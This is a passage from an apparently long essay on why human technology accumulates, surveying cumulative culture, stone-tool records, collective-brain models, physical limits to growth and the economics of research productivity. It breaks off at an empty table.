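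Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, argue that the ratchet does not explain what sets human culture apart, because animal cultures also accumulate changes before they eventually stop. The songs of humpback whales become more complex as they spread between groups. Homing pigeons that fly in pairs find more efficient routes when experimenters keep replacing one of the birds, because each newcomer brings small improvements, but there is a limit to how short a route can get.

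Morgan and Feldman also look at inheritance outside culture. In epigenetic inheritance, chemical marks that affect how genes work pass to offspring without changing the genes' sequence. Parental effects are other ways that parents influence their young. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) gives the example of a young leafcutter ant queen, who takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start a new colony. Ants have done this for millions of years, and their fungus is now genetically different from its wild relatives. Such changes also accumulate and then stop.

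*The transition from animal to human culture*, a simulation study, takes a less generous view of animal traditions, treating them as something that may persist but generally does not improve. Whichever view is right, we still need to explain why human culture kept accumulating, and Morgan and Feldman assess seven possible explanations.

Most of these candidates have fairly obvious counterexamples. Culture lets individuals pass on what they acquired during their lives, but epigenetic inheritance can do this too. People learn from friends and strangers, not just their parents, but whale songs also spread between groups. People produce new ideas with a goal in mind rather than at random, but the chimpanzees in Zambia also had a goal, which was to get peanuts. Three more candidates are culture's effects on the fitness of organisms, the fitness of genes and the course of evolution. Animal traditions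 can have such effects too, since a chimpanzee that learns to crack nuts eats better, and large effects are part of what needs explaining.

Morgan and Feldman choose the remaining candidate, the scope of variation, which is the range of things that culture can transmit. They suggest that this range is open-ended in humans because of how humans think about actions. Morgan's example is making breakfast for his sons. He has to get out the bowls and pots, cook the ingredients and serve the food, and each of these subgoals has steps of its own. Other animals may find it hard to imagine subgoals or long sequences of actions.

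Being able to carry out slightly longer sequences of actions makes many more sequences possible. With ten basic actions, there are 1,110 possible sequences of up to three steps and 1,111,110 of up to six. Most are useless, but an animal limited to three steps can never find the useful ones that need six. Subgoals help even more than a longer memory does. A person who has learned to make a blade can treat "make a blade" as a single step in making a spear, and "make a spear" as a single step in planning a hunt. The full procedure can then be far longer than the person could hold in mind at once.

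The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?*, by the anthropologist Eli Elster, illustrates the difference with a stone for cracking nuts. Chimpanzees might gradually learn which stones are best, but a stone held in the fist can only hit a nut so hard. Tying the stone to a stick gets past that limit because the handle adds leverage. The same discovery also improves axes and spears.

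*Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* (Derex, 2022) distinguishes between improving techniques that use a given set of natural effects and adding new effects, such as leverage. Derex thinks human culture is open-ended because of the second process. This fits Arthur's view that technology begins with natural phenomena that people learn to use. The distinction also explains how a tradition that adds no new effects can improve for a long time and still stop.

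New goals may matter as much as new methods. Elster points out that animal cultures are almost entirely about survival and reproduction, while people have been known to spend six years trying to park in all 211 spaces at a supermarket. Winters and Charbonneau (2026), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution*, built a simulation in which goals and techniques both change. They represent a society's goals as one string of 0s and 1s and its culture as another, and they measure how well the two match:

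effectiveness = 1 − (edits needed to turn one string into the other ÷ length of the longer string)

If the goal string and the culture string are both 1011, effectiveness is 1. If the society takes on a new goal and the goal string becomes 10110, effectiveness falls to 0.8 until the culture string changes to match. Longer strings can produce more resources, but only if they match well, and a society needs resources to keep changing. Most simulated societies ran out of resources. Open-ended growth was rare, and it happened only when goals and culture evolved together, with enough random change to keep disturbing them and enough selection to keep them matched.

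Winters and Charbonneau criticise earlier models, such as the equation for the adjacent possible, for assuming open-endedness from the start. Their own model allows a culture to stagnate, though it represents a society very simply, as a string of digits. It suggests that the ability to think in subgoals might not be enough to keep technology accumulating, because a species could have it and still settle into a routine.

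Morgan and Feldman are persuasive about what needs explaining, but less so about the cause. Calling human culture open-ended mostly restates that it has not stopped accumulating, and their account of the thinking that produces it is still a hypothesis.

### Three million years of stone tools

Stone tools are the best record of when human technology began to accumulate. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, counted the steps needed to make them. To estimate how complex tools can get without cumulative culture, they looked at tools made by other primates, tools made by untrained people and the results of striking stones at random. These took between one and six steps.

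The step counts in the table were reported in ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) and Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*. The dates are from Key (2026), *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*.

| Period | Steps per stone tool | Some first known appearances |
|---|---|---|
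| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2–4 | Flaked stone tools |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 | Hand-axes, bone tools, controlled fire |
| Since 600,000 years ago | 5–18 | Wooden spears, digging sticks and structures |

The maximum number of steps in making a stone tool rose by three in the first 2.7 million years of the record and by eleven in the last 600,000. Paige and Perreault conclude that our ancestors depended on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago. The later rise was spread over about 24,000 generations, so nobody alive at the time would have noticed it, even though it looks like a jump on a graph of human evolution.

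The estimated date also depends on the method. In his 2022 dissertation, *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, Paige compared 1,197 collections of tools with primate tools and random flaking, and concluded that cumulative culture existed by about two million years ago. He was less certain when accumulation sped up. The most likely dates were within the past million years, but archaeologists have also found more sites from that period. A larger sample is more likely to include unusually complex tools, which might explain some of the apparent acceleration.

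The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi told Scientific American that people could have made ropes, nets and wooden structures more than 600,000 years ago that left no trace. A longer procedure also does not always produce a better tool, because an inventor can improve a method by removing steps. *Complexity and technological evolution* argues that two studies often cited as evidence of rising complexity did not measure complexity. One counted outstanding contributions in eleven academic fields, and the other showed that new machines developed from older ones.

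Early toolmaking also shows how long a tradition can last without much improvement. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in the African record of early flaked tools long enough to suggest that toolmakers had forgotten the technique, so they may have passed it on for more than a million years. But *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying*, a 2025 review, finds only weak evidence that the first toolmakers needed to copy know-how. If each toolmaker could have worked out the technique alone, it could have survived without accurate copying.

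Neanderthal tools took 9 to 13 steps to make, and some were more complex than those *Homo sapiens* made at the time. The two species may have inherited cumulative culture from a common ancestor. This makes it hard to explain how cumulative culture began by a mutation that only *Homo sapiens* had, although such a mutation could have mattered later.

### A larger brain or a new ability?

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counted the brain's neurons by dissolving tissue into a uniform suspension and counting the nuclei in samples. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected for a primate brain of its size. Primates pack neurons much more densely than rodents do, and she estimated that a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. By this measure, the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, with around three times as many neurons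 as a chimpanzee's.

Fossils also suggest gradual change. Key describes brains growing larger both within species and from one species to the next, although later humans' brains became far larger than those of other apes. He also describes changes in brain shape, including in the frontal lobes after about 1.7 million years ago. Neuron counts don't show how the brain's connections changed, so a new ability could have arisen in a brain with an ordinary number of neurons.

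Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli proposed such an ability in 2008. They argued that other animals notice relations they can perceive, such as two objects having the same colour, but do not reason about more abstract relations. A person can see that a handle does for a hammer what a long arm does for a thrower, even though the objects look nothing alike. If other animals cannot make such comparisons, that would explain why their discoveries in one area of life do not spread to others. Many animal researchers disagreed, and it is hard to design a test that an animal could not pass by using a simpler rule.

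Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues think humans have a mental language for describing patterns in terms of simpler ones. In one experiment, they showed people and baboons six four-sided shapes and asked them to pick the odd one out. French adults, preschool children and Himba adults in Namibia with little schooling all found this easier when the shapes had right angles, parallel sides or other regularities. The baboons learned the task but did not show this effect. This is good evidence that people and baboons see shapes differently, but it doesn't show that the difference made technology possible.

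The linguist Noam Chomsky goes furthest in claiming a jump. His proposed operation, "Merge", joins two items into a unit that can itself be joined to something else. For example, "stone" and "axe" make "stone axe", which can then combine with "sharp". Chomsky argues that Merge cannot exist in partial form, because an operation either applies to its own results or it does not. He therefore thinks it appeared suddenly, probably through a small genetic change.

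The archaeological record looks more gradual. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* breaks the striking of a flake from a stone into goals and subgoals. It finds four nested levels in the earliest common method and six in a later one, which also required preparing the surface before striking it. So the capacity for nesting subgoals may have grown a level at a time. Chomsky could reply that Merge came suddenly, while memory, which limits how deeply people can nest things in practice, grew gradually. In that case, a sudden origin would be very hard to detect from tools. He could also reply that Merge belongs to language and thought and has little to do with striking stones.

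Culture also changed the brain. Better tools could have provided better food, which could have supported a larger brain, which could have learned to make better tools. Key reviews many such loops and acknowledges how many of them rest on logical conjecture. In one piece of evidence, researchers taught volunteers to make stone tools and found that the training changed connections in their brains.

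### The collective brain

Bigger brains alone were not enough for technology to keep accumulating. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, and for most of that time nobody farmed or smelted metal. Technology has since advanced far too quickly for brain evolution to explain much of the change. Another possible explanation is that much of the progress comes from groups. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces this idea to Bernard Mandeville, who wrote in 1714 that innovation often owed more to time and collective effort than to individual genius.

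In *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes humans as a cultural species. He developed this idea into the collective-brain hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a population's technology depends on its size and how well connected its people are, because more people produce more good ideas and lucky mistakes for others to copy. His best-known example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a much simpler set of tools than the mainlanders and had stopped making bone tools.

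Henrich's 2004 model tries to explain this. Everyone in a new generation copies the most skilled person in the last one. Most learners do worse than the expert, but a few do better, and the next generation copies the best of those. With *N* people, the average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short of the expert's skill, and β is how much the copies vary. The first term lowers skill, and the second raises it because a larger population is more likely to contain an exceptionally good learner. Skill holds steady when the population size *N* equals e raised to the power of (α/β − 0.577). This takes about 620 people for an easier skill, where α is seven times β, and about 4,550 for a harder one, where α is nine times β. A population of 2,000 could therefore keep the easier skill but would gradually lose the harder one.

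Laboratory experiments support parts of the idea. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, a review, reports that people accumulate improvements more readily when they can teach each other or use language, and when they work in larger or partly connected groups. Partial connection may help because separate groups can try different approaches before sharing them. In some experiments, people improved a device over several "generations" without understanding why it worked, as long as they copied the successful versions.

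Krist Vaesen and three colleagues published the main objections in 2016. Henrich's model assumes that learners can find and copy the best person in the whole population, but in many small societies people learn crafts mostly from their parents. If everyone learned only from their parents, a distant expert wouldn't affect most people, and population size would matter much less. Henrich and his supporters reply that children often learn the basics from their parents and later improve by copying someone better.

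The evidence from real societies is also mixed. In some studies of farming and fishing peoples on Pacific islands, larger populations had more tools, but among hunter-gatherers the risks of the local environment often predict the number of tools better than population size does. Vaesen and colleagues add that archaeologists rarely know how many people lived in a region tens of thousands of years ago. Tasmanians may have given up some tools because they no longer needed them.

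The effect of population size also depends on how complexity is defined. The study that counted nested levels defines it by how much the parts of a technique depend on each other. In models that use this definition, population size has a much weaker effect, because changing one part often spoils another and extra learners therefore find few useful changes.

These objections count against using population size to explain particular episodes, but they do not show that groups are unimportant. No one could build a modern computer alone, and any technique disappears if nobody learns it. The objections also leave open whether population size matters more than how people teach, specialise and share what they know.

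### How a small difference can have large results

Explaining why human technology keeps accumulating requires both minds and groups. Chimpanzees live in groups, learn from each other and have had tools for a very long time, so more companions and more time would probably not have led them to steam engines. Apes raised by people have learned remarkable things, but none has started an open-ended technology. But a human raised without any culture would probably not reinvent even the hand-axe. A gradual change in minds most likely made continued accumulation possible, and most of the growth since then has probably come from groups and the knowledge they pass on.

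A simple calculation shows why the change in minds could have been small. If a group invents one technique from scratch each generation and forgets 5% of those it knows, its stock settles at 20, where gains and losses balance. If the group also builds on what it knows, so that every 100 known techniques lead to four more each generation, the net loss falls to 1% and the stock settles at 100. With 4.9 more per 100, the stock settles at 1,000, and with five or more it grows without limit.

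If every 100 existing techniques yield six new ones instead of four, a stock that would have stopped at 100 grows without limit. A small improvement in copying, planning or teaching could make that difference, and so could better contact between groups. The two societies might look almost the same for many generations before the slower one stopped accumulating techniques. The calculation assumes that old techniques keep yielding new ones at the same rate, so it can't show that human technology will grow forever.

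It does suggest that the step from apes to humans may be a poor guide to what a still more capable mind would do. If that step removed the ceiling on growth, raising the rate from six per 100 to eight would only make the stock grow faster. A larger change would require the new mind to find kinds of technique that people cannot find at all, just as chimpanzees apparently cannot find the handle.

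## Is there an end to what can be invented?

Human technology has kept accumulating so far, but this does not show that it always will. Physical law rules out some inventions, such as a machine that runs for ever without a source of energy. If physical law allows only a limited number of important inventions, a civilisation that keeps inventing will eventually have nearly all of them and so reach technological maturity.

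### The completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, turns this idea into his Technological Completion Conjecture. He proposes that if scientific and technological development efforts do not "effectively cease", they will eventually produce "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He counts a technology as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints. He defines technology broadly, as useful information that people can pass on, so it includes languages and double-entry bookkeeping as well as tractors.

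The conjecture has no deadline and applies only if research continues, so a civilisation that dies out or gives up research would not count against it. Neither would one that has a capability but chooses not to use it.

Bostrom compares research effort to sand poured into a large box whose space represents all the basic capabilities. Where the sand lands affects which corners fill first, but the whole box fills if the pouring continues. A society might neglect solar power for a century, for example, but better materials and instruments would eventually make it so easy to develop that even a small effort would be enough. So the conjecture can be true even though the order of inventions is only loosely fixed.

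The box in this comparison is finite. If there are infinitely many basic capabilities, people could eventually get each one without ever having them all, just as someone counting 1, 2, 3 and so on eventually reaches any given whole number but never finishes. The conjecture would then be true, but people would never reach technological maturity.

Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would ever achieve it, or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so. The first requires more than a long series of feasible steps, since those would only take a long time to complete. A permanent obstacle would have to be more like an enormously complex machine that tolerates no errors and whose parts nobody can test separately. A more capable mind could matter most in this case, since a designer who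 got the whole machine right at the first attempt would not need intermediate steps.

### What counts as a basic capability?

Bostrom does not define "basic" when he states the conjecture, so it is unclear which capabilities the conjecture covers. Flying across an ocean is presumably a basic capability, while doing it in an aircraft with exactly 312 seats is not. It is less clear whether crossing in five hours instead of ten, or in four and a half, counts as a further basic capability. Counting each speed separately gives an infinite list, even though no speed can exceed that of light. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, a short encyclopedia entry, leaves out the words "important basic". That makes the claim much less plausible, because it would then include endless trivial capabilities that nobody would bother to develop.

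Constructor theory might make the list more precise. In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch (2012) proposes rewriting the laws of physics as statements about which physical transformations are possible and which are impossible. The theory's ultimate goal, according to *Tests of constructor theory* (2026), is to describe a "universal constructor", a machine that could make anything any other device could make in the same circumstances. It would find its own power and raw materials, and its users would only have to supply a program.

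In one sense, a civilisation with a universal constructor would have finished making progress in manufacturing, because no later machine could make anything that this one couldn't. But the civilisation would still need to write programs for it, and might never run out of useful ones. Similarly, programmers have kept finding new uses for general-purpose computers since engineers built the first ones in the 1940s. *Tests of constructor theory* predicts that someone will prove that simpler machines could build a universal constructor, but nobody has done so yet.

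The conjecture is hard to test because it has no deadline. If people fail to develop something for a thousand years, they might still succeed in the next thousand. Successes can't confirm it either unless we know everything that is possible. The best available method is "theoretical applied science", the engineer Eric Drexler's term for using established physics to work out what future devices could do before anyone can build them. Researchers could list such devices now and check in 200 years how many exist. If people badly wanted one of them and still couldn't build it after several thousand years of serious work, the conjecture would look much weaker, though not strictly disproved.

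### Growth and the number of atoms

Another argument for an end needs no list of capabilities. Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, assumes that the world economy grows by 2% a year, which doubles it about every 35 years. After 8,200 years, it would have grown by a factor of

1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms. Karnofsky's high estimate is 5.4 × 10⁶⁹, which treats all of the galaxy's mass as hydrogen, the lightest element. At that estimate, each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's. Other galaxies would not help, because even light could cross only a small part of our own in that time.

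The economist Robin Hanson had made a similar argument in *Limits To Growth*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He starts with an economy that doubles every 15 years, which would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in 10,000 years. He then tries one that doubles once a century, or grows by about 0.7% a year. After a million years, it would have doubled 10,000 times and grown by a factor of about 10³⁰¹⁰. Hanson estimates that there are about 10⁷⁰ atoms within a million light years, so each atom would have to support 10²⁹⁵⁰ people at today's standard of living.

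Finding more matter barely changes these results. If the galaxy had 10¹⁴⁰ atoms instead of 10⁷⁰, an economy growing at 2% a year would catch up with the larger number only about 8,100 years later. The supply of new matter would also grow slowly. Even if travellers spread out at almost the speed of light, the volume they could reach would grow with the cube of time, and after 10,000 years it would be growing by only 0.03% a year.

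Energy runs out sooner. On his blog Do the Math, the physicist Tom Murphy calculates that if energy use grows by 2.3% a year, or roughly tenfold each century, people will need the Sun's entire output in about 1,350 years. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) reports that they would need the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years. Fusion power on Earth would not remove the limit, since the reactors would have to produce more power than the Sun.

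A faster-growing economy would reach the limit sooner. Karnofsky calculates that an economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most 20 years.

These calculations are very strong evidence that the use of matter and energy can't keep growing at anything like today's rates. They are weaker evidence about invention, because a new idea does not always need more matter.

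### Physical limits on information

Perhaps a civilisation could keep growing by doing more computation with the same matter. But computation has physical limits too.

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. A memory cell that holds a 0 or a 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the cell and its surroundings can't fall, so the cell has to release some heat into its surroundings. The least energy needed to erase one bit is

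*E* = *kT* ln 2

*k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin. At room temperature, the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Sun's whole output could power about 10⁴⁷ erasures a second at that temperature, and a hundred times as many at 3 kelvin. The limit applies to erasing information, not to every step of a computation. A "reversible" computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle avoid most of this energy use until it had to clear its memory.

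The Bekenstein bound, which the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981, limits how much information a region can hold. For a sphere of radius *R* with total energy *E*, the maximum number of bits is

*I* = 2π*RE* ÷ (ħ*c* ln 2)

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and *c* is the speed of light. A kilogram of matter in a sphere with a radius of ten centimetres could hold at most 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. Actual devices would hold far less. Center on Long-Term Risk quotes the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate for an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram, which could store about 10³¹ bits and perform 10⁵¹ operations a second. Lloyd calculated that computers would get there in 250 years if their speed and memory kept doubling every two years.

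If a region can hold only a finite number of bits, it has finitely many distinguishable states. Bostrom points out that any closed system with finitely many states must eventually stop changing or start repeating. A civilisation permanently limited to a finite amount of space and energy would therefore eventually run out of new ideas.

Running out of things to invent would take an extremely long time. The number of designs that 10³¹ bits can describe is finite, but no civilisation could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

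### Can value grow without matter?

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, objected in Econlib (2009) that economics "is about value, not matter". A good novel uses no more paper than a bad one. Caplan thought virtual reality would take this much further, since everyone could rule a simulated utopia that would not need to be accurate in every microscopic detail.

Hanson replied with a bet. Suppose a person living at bare subsistence can either move to today's average standard of living, which he puts at 20 times higher, or roll 69 ten-sided dice and move to a standard 10¹⁴⁰ times higher only if every die shows a 1. If the benefit of income rises with its square root, the safe choice is worth √20, or about 4.5. The gamble has a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance of a prize worth 10⁷⁰, so its expected value is at least 10, and the person should take it. Hanson can't believe that any virtual world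 would be good enough to justify such odds.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that benefit rises with the square root of income, however. Economists often assume instead that it rises with the logarithm of income, so that each doubling is worth the same. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3 and that of 10¹⁴⁰ is about 322, so the person should gamble only if the chance of winning is better than about 1 in 108. A life 108 times as far above subsistence as today's average, by this measure, is hard to picture, but it is much less absurd than the one implied by Hanson's dice example.

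Hanson has a better argument, based on prices. By his definition, someone with an income 10¹⁴⁰ times subsistence could buy a subsistence living with 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of that income. If this living takes a tonne of food and water a year, or about 10²⁹ atoms, then at the same price per atom the person could buy every atom in the galaxy with 10⁻⁹⁹ of a year's income. Almost all spending would have to go on things that needed almost no matter, while matter, which everyone would still need to stay alive, would cost almost nothing. It is hard to see why nobody would buy it all up and raise the price.

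In Econlib's *Robin's Atoms*, Caplan imagined a universe containing only one person and a virtual reality machine in which whatever the person thinks happens. He asked why we shouldn't call that person's standard of living infinitely higher than ours. Hanson replied by asking whether the person would give up half of a normal income for an arbitrarily small chance of using the machine. Someone who valued the machine infinitely would have to say yes, but few people would.

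In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky tries to be as generous as possible to Caplan's side. He imagines that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person who enjoys a whole year of such seconds. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach even that total in 9,150 years. For growth to continue for another 1,200 years, each person's year would have to become about 20 billion times better. Karnofsky admits he has not proved such growth impossible. His argument applies only if 2% growth means 2% more of whatever people really value, and official statistics might keep rising without that.

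### Will we run out of art?

Hanson had also claimed that people will discover all useful science and technology within the next million years. In Econlib (2010), Caplan asked whether Hanson would say the same about art. Caplan would object to the reply that scientists look for truth, which is limited, while artists create things, because he doubts that "useful" is more like "true" than like "interesting". Even if science were complete, people might keep finding new applications for it.

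In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson agreed that our descendants will always find new stories, art and theorems, because there are too many combinations to exhaust. But he expects the gain from finding them to end, since each new work will have close substitutes among billions of older ones, so people won't get much more from it than their ancestors got from the last million works.

Music is a good example. A person who listened to three-minute songs for 16 hours a day over 80 years would hear about nine million of them. If a civilisation already has a billion excellent songs, nobody can hear even 1% of them, so one more makes almost no difference to any listener. Composers could keep writing songs forever without making listeners much better off. People do value novelty for its own sake, but Hanson thinks this can't contribute much to economic growth.

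The comparison with technology is less exact than either of them suggests. A patient with an incurable disease gains nothing from even billions of medicines for other diseases, so the first cure has no close substitute. By the time someone invents a tenth cure for the same disease, patients already have nine alternatives. Hanson's argument therefore works well once people have met most of their important needs, and it depends on there being a limited number of those needs.

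Hanson's claim is also limited to "creatures like us". He accepts that someone could create beings who got more and more value from ever rarer discoveries, but he doubts that they would evolve naturally. The physical limits on information would still apply to such beings, although a commenter on Overcoming Bias noted that the Bekenstein bound limits the number of states in a region, not how valuable any of them is.

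### Problems without end

David Deutsch makes the best-known case for unlimited progress. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that, with the right knowledge, people could achieve any physical transformation that the laws of nature don't forbid. He calls a problem "soluble" if the right knowledge would solve it (extracted in *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, a reader's notes on the book). He thinks people will always face new problems and that these will be soluble too.

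David Deutsch doesn't expect physics to end with a final theory either. In John Horgan's *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he guessed that deeper theories would always reveal deeper problems. The history of physics fits that guess so far. Newton's theory of gravity left a small part of Mercury's orbit unexplained, and Einstein's theory explained it but led to new puzzles about black holes. But a few centuries of physics can't show that there is no final theory.

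He also argues that anyone who thinks some problem is insoluble needs to explain why. In *About Whether Solutions in General Are Possible* (Deutsch, 2007), he wrote that there is no "anthropocentric spite" in physical law that allows human improvement to go so far and no further. This is a good reply to people who just feel that there must be a limit, but a weaker one to Karnofsky and Hanson, who give specific physical reasons why growth must slow.

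In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch whether computation, economic value and perhaps knowledge would be limited if people could only reach a finite amount of matter. Deutsch replied that it makes little sense to rely on today's picture of the distant future, because theories of cosmology change about every decade and nobody knows what happens at the smallest scales. He guessed that there are no such limits, but said that even if there were, people could still choose how to use their finite resources, whether for mathematics, music or something nobody has invented yet.

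The first part of this reply is reasonable about the very long run, since new physics might allow more computation, though it might also allow less. Exponential growth uses up extra capacity so quickly that only an extraordinary discovery would make much difference. The second part largely accepts Patel's point. If people can store only a fixed number of bits, they can choose which ideas to keep, but they can't keep adding to them for ever. That leaves the claim that no particular subject is closed to them, which is a different kind of openness. Deutsch does not think progress is guaranteed, and said that people could start declining tomorrow.

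### What Gödel's theorem adds

Mathematics seems to offer a proof that some knowledge is inexhaustible. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that if a consistent set of axioms includes basic arithmetic, and a computer could list the axioms, then some true statement about whole numbers can be neither proved nor disproved from them. Mathematicians can add that statement as a new axiom, but the theorem then applies to the larger set too, and so on for ever.

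Mathematicians would have an endless supply of theorems even without Gödel's result. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication has infinitely many theorems, even though a computer program could settle every statement in it. Gödel showed that no single method can settle every statement in ordinary arithmetic, so mathematicians may always need new ideas as well as more time.

The physicist Freeman Dyson argued that physics must be inexhaustible for the same reason. Deutsch doesn't think undecidable mathematics would stop people from understanding physical law. He told Patel that if the laws included a function nobody could evaluate, physicists could write it down as *f*(*x*) and still study its properties. They couldn't make some predictions, but they can't predict everything now either.

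Gödel's theorem applies less directly to useful technology than to mathematics. Engineers normally ask limited questions, such as whether a bridge of a given size will stand for a hundred years. A large enough computer could in principle answer that by simulating the bridge to the required accuracy, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent this. The theorem matters for questions about infinitely many cases, such as whether every whole number has some property. Some answers to these questions have turned out to be useful, as number theory did for encryption, but nothing in Gödel's proof suggests that the supply of useful answers is endless.

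### Four things that might run out

People in this debate are often talking about different quantities. Knowledge, designs, capabilities and economic value can each have a limit when the others don't, or they can reach their limits at very different times.

| Quantity | Is there a limit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Yes, if people can only ever reach finite space and energy | Finite memory has finitely many states |
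| Distinct designs | Yes for any given size, but there are too many to try | The Bekenstein bound |
| Basic capabilities | Probably, if we count them broadly | Physical law limits speed, efficiency and so on |
| Economic value | Its growth rate almost certainly has to fall | Matter and energy are scarce, and new things have close substitutes |

Bostrom's conjecture, Hanson's forecast, Deutsch's view that explanation has no final stage and Caplan's view that people will never run out of art could all be true of the same civilisation. A million years from now, such a civilisation might be able to cure every disease, travel at nearly the speed of light and make any object from a program. Its economy might grow by only a tiny fraction of a percent each year as it spread into space, while its mathematicians and composers still produced new work every day. In Business Insider's *Futurist economist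 predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, Hanson describes the space of possible designs as effectively infinite, though he expects the returns from searching it to shrink greatly.

Hanson and Deutsch disagree about whether physics will keep providing new kinds of capability. Hanson expects people to learn "everything worth knowing about how to arrange atoms", while Deutsch expects deeper theories to keep opening up new possibilities. A list of basic capabilities from 1850 would have left out nuclear power, because nobody knew that atoms had nuclei. Today's lists could have similar gaps. But newly discovered effects may become harder to use. Physicists needed a 27-kilometre accelerator to find the Higgs boson in 2012, and nobody has yet found a practical use for the particle itself. If the remaining unknown physics appears only under such extreme conditions, people could discover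 nearly all the basic capabilities long before they finish discovering the laws of physics.

The fundamental limits are also a long way off. Computers could keep doubling in power for centuries before reaching Lloyd's limit, and energy use could grow for more than a thousand years before matching the Sun's output. If invention is already getting harder, it is more likely because the next idea is hard to find than because few possible ideas remain.

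## Are new ideas getting harder to find?

Far more people do research now than a century ago, but technology as a whole doesn't seem to improve any faster. Many economists conclude that new ideas are getting harder to find. They measure this with research productivity, the rate of technological improvement divided by the research effort behind it. Under the standard equation for growth, a continued fall in research productivity doesn't imply that progress will eventually stop.

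### The idea production equation

Growth economists often write the relationship between research and progress as

growth rate of *A* = α × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

*A* is the level of technology, measured for example by how much an economy can produce from a given amount of labour and machinery. *S* is research effort, and α is a constant that sets the scale. If λ is less than 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so twice as many of them make less than twice the progress. β measures how much harder the next 1% improvement becomes as technology advances.

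In a 1990 model, the economist Paul Romer in effect set β to zero. A fixed number of researchers could then keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate for ever, and doubling their number would double the rate. But *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) notes that the American economy has grown by about 2% a year for 200 years despite large increases in research spending. In 1995 Charles Jones explained why growth had not sped up by making β positive.

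Growth can still be steady when β is positive. The growth rate of *A* stays constant if *S*^λ rises exactly as fast as *A*^β. The first of these grows at λ times the growth rate of *S*, and the second at β times the growth rate of *A*, so

growth rate of *A* = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of *S*

If λ is 1 and β is 2, research effort that grows by 4% a year sustains technological growth of 2% a year. Technology doubles in about 35 years, which makes the next 1% improvement four times as hard, but by then there is also about four times as much research.

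If research effort stays constant instead, technology gains α*S* ÷ *A* each year, so a technology that is twice as advanced improves by half as much. The solution is

*A* = √(*A*₀² + 2α*St*)

where *A*₀ is the starting level and *t* is time. In the long run, *A* grows as the square root of time. In suitable units, technology reaches level 10 in year 100, level 100 in year 10,000 and level 1,000 in year 1,000,000. Its growth rate is 0.5% in year 100 and 0.005% in year 10,000. The rate tends to zero, yet technology eventually passes any level one cares to name. Ideas can therefore get harder to find for ever without running out.

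### Measuring research productivity

The best-known evidence that β is positive comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, then compares this number with the growth rate of whatever the researchers were trying to improve.

Their main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. This doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay that criticises the study's conclusion, puts the fall in research productivity at about 7% a year. It also reports the study's results for farming, where yields of major American crops grew by a steady 1.5% a year from 1969 to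 2009 while research on them increased between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. For the whole economy, it reports that research effort has grown about twentyfold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) cites the finding that research productivity for the whole economy halves every 13 years. At that rate, research effort would have to double every 13 years, or grow by about 5.5% a year, to keep growth constant.

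Dividing by graduate wages may overstate the growth in research effort. More people go to university than in the past, so the average graduate may be less able, and the wage of an equally talented researcher may have risen faster than the average graduate's. In *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019), Bloom and colleagues repeat their calculations with wages that rise by an extra 1% a year. The table gives some of the results. The last column, 2^β, shows how many times as much research a 1% improvement takes once the technology has doubled. Where there are two figures, they come from two measures of research effort.

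| Technology | Yearly change in research productivity | β | Research needed after a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
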